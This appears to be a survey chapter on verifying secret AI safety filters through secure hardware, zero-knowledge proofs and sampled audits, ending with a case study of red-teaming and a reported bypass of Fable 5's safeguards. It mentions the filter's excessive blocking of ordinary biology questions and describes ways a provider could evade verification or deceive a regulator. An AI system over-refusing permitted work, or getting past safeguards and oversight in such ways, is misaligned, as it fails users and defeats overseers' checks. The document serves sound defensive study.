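Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could get attestations from several kinds of TEE, but each extra one is another place from which the filter could leak. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 2% chance of being broken. If users require matching attestations from all three, the chance that a provider can forge them is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one leaks the filter is almost 6%.

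Even this might not satisfy rival governments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that hostile states are unlikely to trust commercial hardware makers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. It recommends that each side use its own processors and compare the results.

### Calls that leave the TEE

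An attestation covers the code inside the TEE, but that code may depend on services elsewhere. In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, even the Llama Guard filter ran on an outside service. The attestation showed that the wrapper had sent the text to that service and used the reply, but not which model produced it. Although the wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, it cannot verify that the service is running the model it advertises.

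The same problem affects routers, companies that forward requests from apps to various model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running a router inside a TEE so that a dishonest operator can't tamper with the traffic. Proving what happened at the model provider's end would still require the provider's cooperation.

A hidden filter's weights therefore have to be in the TEE. The main model can stay outside, because the wrapper can filter answers from any source. This would save a lot of money, as the filter is usually much smaller than the main model. But it doesn't work well for a filter that reuses the main model's internal calculations, such as Cunningham and colleagues' first classifier. A provider could send that filter harmless-looking numbers from a different conversation, and the filter would correctly give them a low score.

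### Requests that never reach the wrapper

A provider could run the audited filter in a TEE for the public and send its largest client's requests to a server without a TEE. Every attestation would still be genuine. Each attestation is evidence about only one answer, so no number of them can prove that the filter checked every answer.

Providers should at least attach an attestation to every answer without being asked. In the Proof-of-Guardrail chat demonstration, users type a command to request the full attestation document. If a service produced attestations only for people who asked in advance, it could run the filter only on their requests. If every answer carries an attestation, the provider can't tell who will check. If it skipped the filter on one answer in a thousand, someone who checked 3,000 random answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing or invalid attestation.

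A provider can also end the encrypted connection inside the TEE, as the router in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* does. If the secret key for a web address exists only there, nothing outside the TEE can answer requests to that address. The provider could still give a favoured client a different address, so someone has to look for other routes into the service.

*Auditor in a box* leaves that job to an outside human evaluator with broad access to the company, who would set up the automated checks and return periodically to confirm that they were still connected to the live service. The evaluator would also look for activity that the checks didn't cover.

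Cankaya instead proposes that simple devices on the data centre's cables hash all the traffic to and from the AI servers. Only the hashes would leave the building. A verifier could later pick some at random and require the company to produce the matching data in a secure room on site, where computers would repeat the calculations to check whether they accounted for the traffic. Missing data would count as a failure. To adapt this to filters, the verifier could also require every sampled answer to have an attestation from the wrapper, which would expose a client whose requests bypassed the wrapper.

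The proposal is still a draft for comment. It requires guards or cameras to stop anyone from bypassing the devices, and servers that can reproduce their earlier calculations closely enough to compare. Cankaya designed it for treaties between hostile states, and expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors.

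## Showing that a hidden filter ran, with zero-knowledge proofs

A provider that owns its data centre could tamper with the secure hardware inside it, so outsiders may want evidence that doesn't depend on a chip. A zero-knowledge proof offers this, because users can check it on their own computers. Researchers proposed such proofs for secret government rules years before anyone could produce them for a large language model.

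### Proving that a secret rule decided a case

Some authorities can't publish their rules. If a tax office revealed how it chooses which returns to examine, cheats would adjust theirs. But a taxpayer whose return it examines may wonder whether the rule picked her or an official did. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues try to reassure her with what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the authority decides under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. It can announce a secret rule by committing to it:

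1. Before it decides anything, the authority publishes *A*, a commitment to its rule.
2. For each case it publishes *B*, a commitment to the person's data, and *C*, a commitment to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the decision in *C*.
4. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the authority to open all three.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the decision. If every proof refers to the same *A*, the authority used one rule for everyone. The proof also shows that the authority could open its commitments, because computing the proof requires the rule and the random values. With a commitment alone, the public might learn only during a lawsuit that the authority had committed to gibberish.

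Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the lottery through which the US State Department grants 50,000 visas a year. A programming error led the department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery, and some applicants suspect favouritism. Under their proposal, the department would commit to its software and the applications, let outsiders contribute to the random draw, and prove that the software produced the announced winners. The proof wouldn't show that every application came from a real person, so officials could still insert invented entries and give away any visas these won.

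Similar schemes exist for secret laws and secret surveillance. Goldwasser and Park want the public to be able to check that government records comply with secret rules. In one variant, an agency pays a fee based on what its records contain, such as a fee for breaking a regulation, without showing the records to anyone else. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) deals with US courts, which seal many surveillance orders and forbid companies from telling the affected users. Its system also produces overall statistics through multi-party computation, which lets courts add up secret numbers without showing them to one another.

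| Proposal | What stays hidden | What the proof shows | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues | the rule, the personal data and, if necessary, the decision | the committed rule gave this decision | the person concerned and the public |
| Goldwasser and Park | the secret laws and the records | the records comply with the laws | the public |
| Frankle and colleagues | surveillance orders and how police and companies carry them out | their actions are consistent with what they committed to | the public |

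Frankle and colleagues found their methods efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. But comparing a few facts about court orders takes far less computation than running a neural filter.

### The statement for a safety filter

A safety filter fits the protocol of Kroll and colleagues, with the filter as the rule, the conversation as the data and the verdict as the decision. The user already has her request and the answer, so the provider doesn't need to hide them from her. It proves this statement:

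> The provider knows weights *w*, a threshold *t* and salts *r*₁ and *r*₂ such that Com(*w*; *r*₁) = *C*₁, Com(*t*; *r*₂) = *C*₂, and *F*(*w*, request, answer) < *t*.

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the published commitments, and *F* is the public procedure that prepares the text and computes the score. If the provider published a single Merkle root, it also proves that both commitments are in the tree with that root.

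*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to the training of language models, calls the secret values the witness. A proof must hide the witness and also be sound, meaning that a provider without a valid witness has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. Checking the proof should also be much quicker than repeating the original calculation.

If a regulator wants to check the proof without reading the conversation, the provider can replace the request and answer with commitments, which the user can open if she decides to complain. The provider could also prove that a refused request scored at or above the threshold, so that it can't blame the filter for a refusal it made for another reason.

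### A filter small enough to check by hand

Suppose a filter counts three things in a request: names of dangerous organisms, requests for quantities, and references to a school lesson. Its secret weights are 4, 5 and −3, and its secret threshold is 10. A teacher's question contains one of each, so its score is 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. This is below the threshold, so the service answers.

The provider has published a Pedersen commitment to each weight and to the threshold. Multiplying these commitments adds the numbers inside them, so anyone can use the counts in the question to compute a commitment to its score. Dividing the threshold's commitment by the score's commitment gives a commitment to the difference, 10 − 6 = 4. The provider then uses a range proof to show that this hidden difference is at least 1.

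| The teacher learns | The teacher doesn't learn |
|---|---|
| her question scored below the threshold | that it scored 6, or how close it came |
| the weights and threshold match the published commitments | that the weights are 4, 5 and −3 and the threshold is 10 |

She can learn more from a refusal, as she could with any visible filter. If she asks again with two requests for quantities, the score is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 and the service refuses, so she knows that asking for quantities raises the score. The proof doesn't change how much she learns this way.

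### Turning a neural network into equations

A neural network repeats the teacher's calculation many times. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products, and passes the sums through a non-linear function. To prove the result, the provider writes all the steps as equations between whole numbers and shows that it knows values that satisfy them all.

Proving the multiplications takes relatively little computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method, called sumcheck. It checks a claim about the sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover must reply consistently. A prover that started with a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply.

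Rounding is harder to prove, but without it the numbers would gain digits at every layer until they were too large for the proof system to handle. Suppose a filter multiplies 0.37 by 0.82 and keeps two decimal places. The provider stores the numbers as 37 and 82, multiplies them to get 3,034, and must divide by 100 to return to two decimals. It proves that 3,034 = 100 × 30 + 34 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99, so the rounded result is 0.30. Without the check on the remainder, the provider could write 3,034 = 100 × 10 + 2,034 and claim the result was 0.10.

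Non-linear functions cause similar trouble. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, but numbers in these proofs have no sign, so the provider has to split each one into binary digits, as in a range proof. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the work of proving non-linear steps at 100 to 200 times that of linear ones. Newer systems often use a table of every permitted input-output pair instead, and prove that each pair in the calculation appears in it. A table for 12-bit inputs has 4,096 rows, and one for 24-bit inputs has almost 17 million.

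These steps aren't always the slowest part. When Xia and colleagues measured six provers, the slowest part depended on the proof system and the length of the text, and was sometimes opening the commitment to the weights. Provers are also slow because they use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and because they must keep track of every intermediate result.

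Converting a model to whole numbers can also change its output. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) converted TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The first version kept too little precision and produced nonsense. The repaired version had the same most likely next token as the original in roughly 85% of 334,705 cases. Like compressing the weights, the conversion could move a request across a filter's threshold. The provider can avoid this by using the converted filter on live traffic and giving the auditor the same version.

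### What a proof costs now

Filters vary greatly in size. Meta's Prompt Guard has about 86 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers, and Llama Guard 3 comes in versions with one billion and eight billion. Researchers have mostly tested provers on general language models, some of which are about as large as these filters.

GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, is close to Prompt Guard in size. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a prover for models of this type. *ZKTorch* (2025) tested a more general prover that was six times as fast as its predecessor, and *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports results for a tiny model on a laptop. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of an older prover, zkLLM, for models the size of Llama Guard.

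| Model and prover | Weights | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, Jolt Atlas | 0.25 million | 14 s | not given | 0.5 s | *Jolt Atlas* |
| GPT-2, zkGPT | 124 million | 22 s | not given | not given | Xia and colleagues |
| GPT-2, ZKTorch | about 120 million | 599 s | not given | 12 s | *ZKTorch* |
| TinyLlama, all parts | 1.1 billion | 1,256 s | 26 MiB | 18 s | Lim and Yong |
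| Llama 2, zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| Llama 2, zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s | under 200 kB | not given | Xia and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable. zkLLM runs on a GPU and processed 2,048 tokens in the last test, while Lim and Yong used ordinary processors and at most eight tokens. Their prototype also doesn't hide the weights, so it would not suit a secret filter.

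The newest provers are much faster. *Sable* (2026) calculates that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, while its own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion weights. At those rates, proving that a filter with eight billion weights ran on a 1,000-token exchange would take about four minutes with zkLLM and four to six seconds with Sable. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another recent prover, does hide them and took 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight per token on a larger model.

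Small filters will probably take longer to prove than these rates suggest. At zkLLM's rate, a proof for GPT-2 processing 32 tokens would take about a tenth of a second. The zkGPT test, which Xia and colleagues infer used 32 tokens, took 15.8 seconds. Short texts also take more proving time per token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time only about 1.8 times.

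The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second on a single GPU for a model with 31 billion weights. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, outsiders could not rerun that test as of August 12, 2026, and the company had not said which proof system it used.

### How long a user would wait

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says applications built on AI agents need a response in under a second. A service that held back each answer until its proof was ready would miss that limit, even at the fastest estimated proving time for an eight-billion-weight filter. *zkComposer* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, concludes that the delay "severely degrades user experience".

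But the provider can run the filter normally, deliver the answer and send the proof later. Lim and Yong simulated such a service and found that the check failed when they changed a word of an answer after computing its proof. A late proof is enough for a regulator, but not for a user who has to act on the answer immediately.

The total amount of computing is then a bigger problem than the delay. If a service gives ten million answers a day and each proof takes five seconds on a GPU, the provider would need about 580 GPUs running day and night just for the proofs. At zkLLM's rate, it would need about 28,000.

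Proving several requests together saves some of this work. Lim and Yong put twelve short requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. Most of the proving work involved the model's weights, which the requests shared.

### Proving a random sample

A provider can reduce the computation further by proving only some answers. It commits to a log of the day's requests and answers, and an outsider draws entries at random, as in the sampled audit described earlier. The provider then has to prove that each drawn entry scored below the threshold, and a missing proof counts as a failure. With one proof per thousand answers, the service with ten million answers would need 10,000 proofs a day, which a single GPU could compute at five seconds each.

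However, these proofs show what score the committed filter gives, not that the provider calculated it before delivering the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same point about its proofs for whole models, which are "not about which GPU executed what". A provider could switch its filter off, deliver every answer, and later run the filter only on the sampled entries. The provider would fail the check only on sampled entries that the filter would have blocked.

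Such entries are rare. In the trial by Cunningham and colleagues, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. If a provider with that rate switched the filter off for everyone, 10,000 proofs would have a 99% chance of exposing it. If it switched the filter off for only 1% of its traffic, the chance would fall to about 5%. Regulators could improve the odds by drawing more entries from large customers or sensitive subjects. If the provider had to prove every answer, it could still run the filter after sending an answer, but any answer the filter would have blocked would lack a proof.

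Another option is for the provider to prove only part of each calculation. Lim and Yong divide a model's work into pieces, commit to the numbers that pass between them, and prove a random selection of the pieces. For TinyLlama, they always proved the pieces next to the request and the answer, and varied how many of the other 45 they chose at random.

| Pieces drawn at random | Time to prove | Proof size | Chance of finding one false piece |
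|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 s | 1.25 MiB | 4% |
| 5 | 277 s | 1.77 MiB | 11% |
| 10 | 325 s | 5.08 MiB | 22% |
| all 45 | 1,256 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Checking a few randomly drawn pieces is unreliable for a single verdict, because one false piece may be enough to turn a high score into a low one, and the check would probably miss it. A provider that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each check draws five pieces, twenty separate checks would find the same false piece with a probability of about 90%. Twelve requests packed into one proof share the same draw, so they count as one check.

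The random draw also has to come from outside the provider. If the provider's own commitments determine which pieces it must prove, it can make up a false piece, see whether the draw includes it, and try again if it does. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2 on a laptop.

Song's system also checks random parts of a calculation, but it accepts an answer if the provider did most of the work correctly. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in some categories and still pass. That is strict enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a much cheaper model, but far too lenient for a filter, because the final comparison with the threshold is a tiny share of the computation. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

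Some checks need less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but they suit secret filters poorly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes opening a few random paths through the network, which takes milliseconds. Each opening reveals some of the model's weights, so an attacker who collected enough of them might reconstruct part of the filter. Liu's method in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal patterns with a public reference library and adds about 2% to the running time. Publishing such a library for a secret filter would reveal part of how the filter works.

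### Trusting mathematics or a chip

Someone who accepts a zero-knowledge proof has to trust that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the proof software is correct, but doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. Under those assumptions, the provider can't forge a proof even if it owns every machine involved.

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is about | the code that handled this answer | the score the committed filter gives this answer |
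| The filter's weights are | inside a chip that may leak them | on the provider's own machines |
| A forger needs | a stolen signing key | a mathematical breakthrough or a bug |
| Extra running time | 25% to 38% in the Proof-of-Guardrail test | roughly 70 to 10,000 times |

Reported proving times vary widely. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read a prompt, while Liu gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 times for proofs of this kind.

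The equations are complicated, so bugs are a serious risk. If a programmer forgot the check on the remainder in the rounding example, a provider could prove almost any score, and every user's software would accept the proof. Song had a computer verify many of his system's mathematical arguments, which reduces this risk. But he is a single independent researcher, and he hasn't yet proved that his fastest prover hides the weights.

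Some systems also depend on public parameters made from a secret random number, and anyone who knows that number can cheat, as with Pedersen's commitments. Lim and Yong generated their own test parameters, which is fine for measuring speed, but a real service would need many independent people to create them together, so that a forger would have to corrupt everyone. Systems built only on hash functions don't need such parameters and would probably also survive a large quantum computer, which could break many of the others.

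*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes running every request in secure hardware and also proving a random few in zero knowledge. Even a provider that had stolen its own chip's signing key would risk failing one of the random proofs. In simulations, the system kept 99% of the capacity of an ordinary service.

Neither method shows that every request reached the filter, and both work equally well for a filter that permits everything.

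### The parts a provider could prove today

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes current provers as early-stage infrastructure, not a drop-in replacement for ordinary services. That assessment concerns whole language models, but parts of a filter system are far smaller.

| Part of the service | What a provider could prove |
|---|---|
| Hidden list of blocked names or web addresses | every answer |
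| Filter that adds up a few weighted counts | every answer |
| Neural filter with about 100 million weights | a sample, with each proof taking seconds to minutes |
| Neural filter with one to eight billion weights | a smaller sample, on GPUs |
| Light classifier that reads the main model's internal state | little, because the proof must also cover the main model |
| Effect of a hidden system prompt on the answer | small models only |

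Song is aiming for the last row, since his commitment covers the hidden prompt as well as the model. His prover took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, even though it checked only a sample of the work. A provider can more easily prove that its committed system prompt follows a stated rule, such as never mentioning a political party by name.

A provider could also choose its filters with proofs in mind. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second. If the first were a small separate filter, the provider would need only 550,000 proofs a day for the large second filter, which would take about 32 GPUs at five seconds per proof. But it would still need ten million proofs a day for the small filter, which would take about 2,500 servers at the 22 seconds that zkGPT took for GPT-2.

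## Which public safety claims hidden components can support

Providers usually advertise that their filter works or that their service is safe, and rarely make a specific claim such as "our servers run the filter with root 7c41e09a". The table lists six claims a provider might make about a hidden filter, starting with the easiest to prove.

| Public claim | Evidence needed | Whom the public must trust | Does secrecy prevent it? |
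|---|---|---|---|
| The filter hasn't changed | a root for every version, and attestations that name it | the hardware maker | no |
| Every user gets the same filter | attestations from many users that name the same root | the hardware maker | no |
| The filter checked this answer | an attestation or zero-knowledge proof sent with the answer | the hardware maker, or the proof's mathematics and software | no |
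| The filter catches 99% of harmful requests | tests on new questions, in a signed finding that names the root | the auditor who chose and graded the questions | no, but few people can check the work |
| The filter withstands determined attackers | long attacks by skilled people, repeated after each change | the attackers and whoever reports their results | partly, since a leak could change the answer |
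| The service is safe | more than any set of tests can provide | everyone who builds, runs or inspects it | no, because publishing everything wouldn't prove it either |

### The same filter, for everyone, on this answer

Outsiders can rarely confirm today that a service hasn't changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect silent updates at nine companies that sell access to their own models. A silent update is a change that affects users but that the company doesn't disclose. A change to a safety filter counts even if the model's weights stay the same. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system answering requests was the one described in its safety documents. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that always refers to the same version. DeepSeek replaced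 the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times.

Only Abraham scored the companies, and Bucknall then checked the evidence, so other people might score some companies differently. But a single counterexample would refute the main finding, and Abraham and Bucknall searched for one. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same gap in the documentation of 13 model developers and hosting companies.

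A root computed from all the components would cover the filter, which a fixed model name wouldn't, and it would also change if the provider compressed the weights to save money. Ferrara warns in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that a compressed model can pass the usual short safety tests and still give more biased answers to open-ended questions. He wants evaluators to record the exact configuration they tested. Users would also need attestations that the servers use the components behind the root.

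The claim that every user gets the same filter is often false for ordinary reasons. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5 that system prompts and filter settings vary between its products. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several versions of a filter at once. A central program decides which version each customer gets, so engineers can try a new version on a few customers and quickly revert if it fails. A provider with this platform could truthfully claim that every customer in a certain group gets the filter with a certain root, but it would also have to commit to the rules that define the groups. Two customers in the same group who received different roots at the same time could then prove the claim false.

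Without attestations, outsiders have to examine the answers to infer differences. Researchers do this for models whose weights are public. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Those researchers could compare the services with a reference copy, which nobody outside the company has for a secret filter. *API-TAIL* (2026) says the hard case is a provider that substitutes a cheaper model on only a few requests, and that honest providers use different settings, which can look like cheating. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test requests and send them to the genuine model. Secrecy makes such testing much harder, but it doesn't affect attestations.

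An attestation or proof sent with an answer can also show that the filter checked that answer, but not that the check was effective.

### A valid proof about an empty filter

The small filter in the earlier example multiplied three counts by secret weights of 4, 5 and −3, and the service answered if the total was below 10. Suppose the provider instead commits to weights of 0, 0 and 0. Every request now scores 0, including an explicit request for weapons help. The provider can still open its commitments correctly and prove that each score is below the threshold, and an attestation would still contain the right root. All the user's checks succeed, and because the commitments are hiding, she can't tell the zeros from useful weights.

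The provider could add a proof that the weights aren't all zero, but it could then give a large weight to a word that nobody types. Rules about the weights can't exclude every useless filter, so someone has to test the filter on harmful requests to see what it blocks.

A valid proof can be misleading even if the filter isn't empty. The filter in the Proof-of-Guardrail test missed 46% of unsafe items, although its attestations were genuine. To support a public safety claim, a provider therefore needs a commitment, an audit and proof of execution.

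| The provider has | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| a commitment and an audit | the audited filter is good, but the servers skip it |
| a commitment and proof of execution | the servers run the committed filter, but it permits everything |
| an audit and proof of execution | the auditor tested one filter and the servers run another |

### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection, and the filter blocks them all. If the filter's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A filter that missed 1% or more would therefore block all 300 less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a filter misses nothing, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate 95% upper limit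 on its miss rate.

The table gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at that level of confidence.

| Harmful requests tested | No misses | 1 miss | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the filter treats all versions of a question alike, there are effectively only 30 tests. The plausible miss rate is then almost 10%.

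Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. That is a miss rate of 0.7%, and if the attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 1.9% would be plausible. But the benchmark covers only 41 flaws, with about ten attempts at each, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The safeguards also took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, and the catch rate doesn't show how much the model had done by then.

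The result also applies only to requests like those in the collection. Testing with three hundred English questions provides little evidence about how the system handles requests in Hindi, or an attacker who spreads a request over an hour of conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

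A filter that blocks every request would pass all 300 tests, so the auditor should also report how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Even a low miss rate can let many harmful requests through in a large service. If people sent a million harmful requests a year and the filter missed 1%, 10,000 would get through.

An auditor can run these tests without revealing the filter, but the public has to trust the result. A zero-knowledge proof can remove part of that trust. Luck and colleagues express the statement to prove as

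*f*(*h*, *S*) = 1 and *com* = Commit(*h*; *ρ*).

Here *h* is the secret model or filter, *S* is the set of test questions, *com* is the published commitment and *ρ* is its random value. The function *f* gives 1 if *h* passes the agreed test, such as blocking all 300 questions. At the earlier estimate of five seconds per proof for a large filter on the fastest provers, 300 proofs would take 25 minutes on one GPU. The public would no longer have to trust the auditor to count correctly, only to choose good questions. But everyone who checks this proof needs to see the questions. The provider could then train its next filter on them, and some questions may be too dangerous to publish.

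### Attackers who adapt

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, someone who sends 300 of them has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each has an independent 1% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better. The auditor's 300 questions don't measure resistance to such an attacker, because the auditor wrote them without looking for the filter's weak points.

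To support a claim that its filter resists determined attackers, a provider has to report how skilled the testers were, what access they had, how long they tried and how far they got. It also has to repeat the tests when the filter changes. Results from testers who couldn't see the filter may no longer hold if its details leak.

A filter that no tester has broken may still let harmful requests through. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that external filters can't block every harmful request to every model that has much more computing power than the filters do. The paper concludes that an auditing body should have access to a model's internals, such as its weights, so inspecting only the filter would not be enough.

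### Fable 5 after its launch

The months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 show how hard such claims are to check. In the system card of June 9, 2026, Anthropic used evidence from several groups to conclude that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
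|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's launch safeguards | a few hours, then about two more days | answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty hunters | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two successes, each limited to one task |
| Private bounty hunters | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no successes |
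| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days to adapt an earlier method | exploited one Firefox flaw and completed some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | mostly the same | about 20 hours | no successes |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

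These results support the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier models. They give weaker support to the claim that misuse was "extremely difficult", since AISI got answers to single questions within hours. AISI called its findings interim and warned that the time it had needed didn't measure how robust the safeguards were. The bounty hunters couldn't automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point after a block, though many real attackers could. "Extremely difficult" also has no agreed meaning, so nobody can prove the claim false.

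Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and disagreed that it justified recalling the model. According to the statement, testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

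A narrow bypass is consistent with "not impossible", so the dispute was mainly about how much harm the bypass could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat that comparison, because it doesn't depend on a secret filter.

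The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique "in over 99% of cases". Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent attempts, all blocked, and Anthropic didn't say how many it made. The figure also doesn't cover variations of the technique that an attacker might try next. Anthropic reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found Fable 5 too restrictive.

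Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, then relaxed the filter in August. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the excessive blocking had become a running joke. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, created new training data and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained filter caused about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology requests.

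That figure shows how often the filter acts but doesn't measure its accuracy. Suppose the old filter blocked 100 requests, five of them harmful, and the new one blocks 15. Those 15 could include all five harmful requests or none. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research can serve good or bad ends), but it gave no miss rate.

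Later announcements are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company had started allowing people to use the model to look for software flaws. The figure therefore reflects a change in what counted as a false positive as well as in how often the filter produced one. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic called its safeguards just as robust. AISI and two other organisations had tested the underlying model, which isn't the same as testing the filters.

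| Anthropic's claim | Who could check it | What a commitment would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult" | AISI and the testers Anthropic invited | a record of exactly which filter each group attacked |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | Amazon and CAISI | a way for a later auditor to confirm that it had the old and new filters |
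| The biology filter acts about 85% less often | Anthropic | the same questions run on both versions, to count any harmful requests the new one misses |
| Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's | Anthropic and any testers it admits | evidence that testers attacked the filter that customers got |

A commitment would have shown readers which results no longer applied. AISI attacked the launch version, so its findings don't cover the classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June. A commitment couldn't have settled whether one narrow bypass justified a recall.

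Most of these checks also need the provider's consent. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Zero-knowledge audits typically require the provider's active cooperation too (*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, 2026), so better cryptography wouldn't remove the need for consent.

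### Why a prompt is poor evidence of behaviour

Even if a provider committed to its system prompt, opened it to an auditor and proved that the service used it, the public would still know little about how the model behaves. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that a prompt shows what its developer wants the model to do, not what the model does. An instruction's effect can depend on its wording, the length of the conversation and the model. People also disagree about what an instruction such as "be truthful" requires, and a model responds to it according to statistical patterns learned in training.

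A regulator that relied on prompts could certify a well-written prompt that the model often ignores. Neumann and colleagues also worry that a provider could deliberately deceive the regulator by writing a prompt that satisfies it and using further training to make the model behave differently.

Results in the Fable 5 system card support their argument. Anthropic tested its models in long conversations with and without its chat app's system prompt, and counted how often the models responded appropriately throughout.

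| Subject and model | Without the chat prompt | With the chat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Child safety, Fable 5 | 88% | 96% |
| Child safety, Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% |

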